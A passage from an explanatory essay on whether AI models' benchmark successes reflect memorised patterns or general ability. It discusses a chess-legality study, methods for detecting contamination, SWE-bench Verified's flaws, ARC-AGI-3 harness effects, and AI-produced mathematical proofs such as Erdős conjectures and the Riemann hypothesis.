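- **Common positions** occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. They are mostly well-known openings.
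- **Near-familiar positions** come from ten random legal moves by each side, and don't occur in the database.
- **Random positions** have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Most could never occur in a sensible game.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. Pleiss and colleagues scored the move by centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn's value. The chess program Stockfish evaluates the position before and after the move, and the loss is how much worse the player's position has become. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the best move, a loss of 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

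The table combines the reported results with some GPT-5 figures that follow from the study's averages and percentages.

| | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illegal moves** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| **Average centipawn loss** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
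| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.7 | 72 | 298.8 |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Progress among older GPT models was also much slower on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on common positions but by only 6% on random ones. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, no GPT model without substantial reasoning did better on random positions than a program choosing legal moves at random.

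Pleiss and colleagues rightly put more weight on illegal moves than on centipawn loss, because unfamiliar positions may be harder to play well. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess network, made no illegal moves, but its average loss still rose from 4 centipawns on common positions to 54 on random ones. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should still be able to find a legal move on a strange board, even if it takes longer.

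More than half of Claude's 360 "illegal moves" on random positions seem to come from answers that reached the length limit. Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and 200 of Claude's 500 reached that limit after it began to reason in ordinary text instead of giving its move in the required format. The figures imply that 197 of those 200 contained no legal move. Among the 300 answers that fitted within the limit, the illegal-move rate was 54.3%. This is still very high, but those 300 positions aren't a random sample and may have been the easier ones.

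Random positions also test different rules, because the side to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of common positions. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which rules out most moves that would normally be legal. This partly explains the rise in illegal moves, but even when GPT-4o wasn't in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on near-familiar positions to 51.7% on random ones.

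### Whether reasoning mainly amplifies memory

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that today's methods of step-by-step reasoning act mainly as "amplifiers of memorization". They base this largely on how much GPT-5 gained from moving from minimal to moderate reasoning:

| | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss (centipawns) | 40 | 420 | 547 |
| Reduction as a percentage | 77% | 85% | 65% |
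| Tokens used with moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Percentage reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens | 12 | 36 | 32 |

They emphasise the fourth row, where each 1,000 tokens helps least on random positions. The last row, calculated from the same results, shows almost the opposite. Neither measure is ideal. A player who loses only 51 centipawns a move can't improve by 500, while percentages make a small improvement in already good play look large. Longer calculations also need more tokens, whether or not the player has seen anything similar.

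Reasoning brought the largest absolute gain on random positions and the largest percentage gain on near-familiar ones, none of which were in the database. If it mainly amplified memory, it should have helped most with common positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on near-familiar positions. On random positions it still made them more than 10% of the time, but almost all of these occurred when it was in check. When it wasn't in check, the rate was about 0.9%. These errors look more like overlooked checks than mistakes about how the pieces move.

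The comparison between companies can't settle the question, because Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The study also didn't test any model at high reasoning effort, or any people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for a double check in an unfamiliar notation, but that task is much simpler than choosing a legal move on a crowded random board. The study is good evidence that models which answer quickly apply the rules unreliably in strange positions, but the claim about reasoning goes well beyond its results.

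### How researchers detect contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between copies of a question, paraphrases of it, the document it came from, and later discussions of the test. Each can raise scores by a different amount.

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the questions, but a search for matching words will miss paraphrases. For most leading models they have to rely on the model's behaviour, as in these methods:

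- **Completion.** Researchers apply Carlini and colleagues' test of memorisation to the questions, checking whether the model can finish one from its beginning.
- **Order.** A model that finds the published order of the questions more probable than shuffled orders has probably seen the file. This can't detect questions that it saw one at a time.
- **Added examples.** *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method that puts other examples from the test in the prompt. On new material, these usually make a model more confident. On memorised material, they tend to disrupt its recall and make it less confident.
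- **Small changes.** The sudden drops in performance that Djiré and colleagues looked for picked out at least one known case, the APPS programming problems in StarCoder's training data.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) shows that the completion test can easily mislead. Anand used MATH-500, a well-known set of mathematics problems, and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which predates both competitions.

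| How much of each problem the model saw | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed exactly | 3.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| MATH-500: completed at least approximately | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| New AIME problems: completed exactly | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The model couldn't have memorised the AIME problems, but when given 80% of a problem it could often predict the remaining words, because many of the problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". The same thing happened with MATH-500. When the model was given 60% of each problem, the test flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left.

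Anand corrected for this by comparing different families of models. If most of them can complete a problem, it is probably predictable, but if only one family can, that family has probably memorised it. After this correction, 11.4% of MATH-500 still counted as memorised for the same Qwen model at the 60% setting, compared with at most 1.6% for the five models from other families. His results are also a reason for some caution about the riddle study, which counted near-exact completions of riddles that were often very short.

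The completion test can miss contamination too. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek trained that model further on answers from R1, and the resulting model completed only 2.6%. It may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand has no direct proof of this.

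Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, show how widely estimates of contamination can vary. They examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A web search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated. A second test, which asked six models to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong answer, flagged an average of 72.5%. The second figure is probably far too high, since a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

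Reddy and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions, and the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, improved by nearly 9 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions and never filled in a missing word correctly. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memory, but a fault in reading the model's answers seems much more likely, given how capable it is.

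### The retirement of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the result. The problems and their solutions were already public, so a model could have learned the fixes during training.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why OpenAI decided to stop using the set of coding problems it had released in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

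Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while contamination raises it. The percentages imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. A model could then gain further points by remembering the details that the faulty tests happened to require.

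OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the replacement's problems were broken too. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Such flaws make small differences between high scores hard to interpret, but they don't show that the models can't program.

### Methods from animal and infant psychology

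Mitchell thinks researchers could avoid many of these problems by adopting methods that psychologists developed to study babies and animals, who can't explain how they got an answer. She set out six principles for doing this in a 2026 article. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions one of her cautionary examples, a horse that seemed to do mathematics.

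The horse Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in people's posture. More ordinary sums would never have revealed this. Pfungst had to think of another way Hans could be succeeding and design a test that would prevent it.

In a more recent study, from 2007, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. Most then reached for the helper, which suggested that they judged others by their behaviour. Other researchers later noticed that the climber had bounced at the top. When they made it bounce after it was pushed down instead, babies tended to choose the character that had pushed it.

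Mitchell and her colleagues also distinguish performance from competence in a paper for NeurIPS 2026. A model can give the right answer without having the ability a test is meant to measure, for example because it has memorised a riddle. It can also have the ability and fail to show it, which may have happened when the token limit cut off Claude's chess answers.

A few changes to the chess study could better separate these possibilities. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing people on random positions, giving models a list of the legal moves, and comparing familiar and rare positions with similar material and equal numbers of legal moves. It would also help to match the positions on whether the king is in check and to let every model finish its reasoning.

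## Tests on problems that were not in the training data

An altered riddle still has a familiar original that can mislead a model, so researchers also test models on problems with no such original. A problem can be new in different ways, though, and it helps to distinguish three grades of novelty:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| New instance of a known type | Adding two long numbers that nobody has added before |
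| New combination of known methods | Solving a geometry problem with algebra, before anyone had combined the two |
| New concept | Inventing negative numbers so that 3 − 5 has an answer |

The grade depends on the solver's experience as well as on the problem. A puzzle that requires most people to combine what they know in a new way may be just another instance of a familiar type to someone who has practised on a million similar ones.

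### Coloured grids

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests mostly aim at the second grade. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty square:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
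0 2 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      4 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 2 0      0 0 5  →  0 0 5      0 0 3  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     0 0 5      0 0 0
```

The first example fits the rule "fill the whole column", but the second rules it out, because the square above the 5 stays empty. A rule that fits both is "extend each coloured square down to the bottom". The test grid has two coloured squares, which neither example had, and the answer is:

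```
4 0 0
4 0 3
4 0 3
```

Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 squares and ten colours. They require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry. The designers wanted each version of the test to block a different shortcut:

| Version | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | Recalling answers, or fitting statistics to many examples |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer several rules that interact | Trying every short combination of simple operations |
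| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | Training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, or acting at random until something works |

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step combinations and a trillion six-step ones, so this method is much harder to use on puzzles that need more steps.

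Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025, which had to run on limited computing power, scored 24%.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes some of this progress came from training on ARC-style puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that a hidden test puzzle would be a new example of a type the model had practised. As evidence, the foundation reports that Gemini 3, while working on a puzzle, called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

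Gemini had clearly seen ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of imitation puzzles, because the public puzzles had been on the web for years.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

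The foundation published 25 fairly easy games and kept 110 harder ones private. The private games mostly use mechanics that don't occur in the public ones. The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Random play was a real concern. The rules of a 2025 preview, which *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes, allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The final version stops a model after five times the typical human number of actions on a level, and it scores efficiency as well as success:

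level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that uses five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get that score without completing any game, by finishing only the first level of every five-level game and using between three and four times as many actions as the human baseline.

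The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software through which a model receives information and acts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at each level of reasoning effort:

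| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. With OpenAI's tools, the model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

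OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 squares, so the history could hold about 40 pictures at most. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

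Retained reasoning may not explain the whole difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet OpenAI's tools still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. A better record of the game probably matters a great deal too. On the standard harness, "none" might beat "low" because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in the notes that the harness preserves.

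The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But people keep their memories between moves, so 99.9% is arguably the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as people do.

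OpenAI's tools also don't contain advice about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke built after studying a few public games. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

With the memory tools and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It developed a shorthand for the rules, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to the mechanism of colour 10. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

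ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real-world situations.

### Mathematics with known and unknown answers

Mathematics offers harder problems, and a computer can often check the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose authors know the answers. The best model solved about 5% of an early version in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, so this score is weaker evidence than a score on problems the company had never seen.

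The First Proof project avoided this difficulty by using problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the solutions. In the second round, according to Harvard FAS, the organisers gave four AI systems 24 hours. Expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that many citations were missing and that this might be called plagiarism if a human did it. The missing citations suggest that the proofs relied on other people's methods, but not that the systems had seen the solutions.

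An open problem has no known solution for a model to recall. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had a library of mathematics papers up to 2022 but no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

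GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Choosing the problems in advance matters because companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve.

Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. These attempts were much less controlled and cost over $220,000 in total. One of the three questions dates from 1931 and concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

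Repeated attempts also give some evidence that Astra was not recalling proofs. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, and on first inspection each set of proofs contained three distinct arguments. A model reciting a forgotten proof from its training data would be more likely to produce the same one each time.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about calling the ideas new. A famous problem can be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Astra's proof of a 1962 conjecture about trees in networks, for example, is a short counting argument and is best classed as a new combination, at least until experts have studied it. Quanta Magazine describes a clearer case, in which an AI system solved an Erdős problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important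 problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems. That is about 6% of the problems attempted, but still a remarkable number of open problems. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. If so, those questions may have been easier than problems that people had already tried to solve.

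One of the most important results concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on the line where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width on either side of that line. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which again suggests that the model combined known methods in a new way.

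About 42% of the results came with a full Lean proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement at the top of each proof is the intended problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the whole release. They considered the zeta result fairly safe, because its statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Someone outside OpenAI had also repeated the Lean check.

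OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious ones. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, was still awaiting verification in late November. A number theorist said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, as relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

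Even a valid Lean proof can come with a misleading explanation. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one the paper describes.

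The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November has been checked much more thoroughly. The Lean organisations ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their announcement explicitly covers the statement, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that no outsider had confirmed it.

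The proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key later steps. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new type of mathematics roughly matches the third grade of novelty, and a new connection the second. Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand the proof, so it is too early to say which it contains.

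### Practice and search

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that they depend on stored patterns. On this view, developers train models on tasks very similar to those in the test, then use a lot of computing power to search for a combination of patterns that works.

The part about training is plausible for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems built specially for the test, but it can't inspect everything a company used in training. After March, any developer could have generated thousands of imitation games. Astra's efficient play could come from learning quickly or from having practised similar games. Practice could also explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but so could better general abilities, and the harness made some of the early models look worse than they were.

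Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Astra, without further training, a kind of game invented after its training ended, and letting it keep its memory between moves. If its score fell to almost nothing, its earlier success probably came from practice. If it did nearly as well as before, it must have learned something more general than how to play ARC games.

Attributing the mathematical results to practice does less to weaken them as evidence of general ability. Astra's training data could not have included solutions to Bloom's 68 conjectures, because none existed. Astra had trained on a great deal of other mathematics, as every mathematician has.

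Search contributed to some of the successes. The Navier–Stokes solution took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). But the average result in the October release used the equivalent of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Astra's cheapest solution to an Erdős problem cost $47. Search also works only if the model can recognise promising steps, and the sceptic needs to explain that ability too.

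Lean makes search more useful because it checks whether a model's proof is correct. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. This claim fits the mathematical results well. Success at unfamiliar tasks without such a check would be evidence against it.

### Whether any result could refute the reply

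Whether evidence can refute the sceptic's reply depends on what "rest on stored patterns" means:

| Version of the claim | What would count against it | Has this happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Models repeat solutions from their training data | A verified solution to a problem that had none | Yes |
| Models handle only new instances of types they have practised | A new combination of methods, or success at a kind of task invented after training | Yes in mathematics, probably not yet tested properly in games |
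| Models combine known methods but never add a concept | A concept that experts judge to be new | Not clearly |
| Everything a model does is a recombination of stored patterns | Nothing, if any success counts as recombination | It can't |

A single success would not rule out the first version, since an obscure paper might contain a forgotten solution. But the first version is very hard to maintain for a series of famous problems that experts had worked on for decades.

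The second version has also failed at least one fair test. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. By September, that was no longer true of Astra. A sceptic can still attribute this to practice on similar games, but the mathematical results don't support the sceptic, because some of them combined methods in ways nobody had tried.

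One way to test the third version would be to train a model only on text from before a concept existed, such as physics up to 1900, and see whether it could arrive at relativity. This would be difficult, because there is much less text from that period and a few later documents in the training data could give the idea away. A failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from.

The fourth version is no longer a prediction about AI, because it applies equally well to people, who also work with ideas they have learned from others. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Most human proofs also rely on such structures. To make the claim testable, a sceptic would have to say in advance which problems no recombination of known methods could solve. At the end of October,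 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures could still be used for such a prediction.
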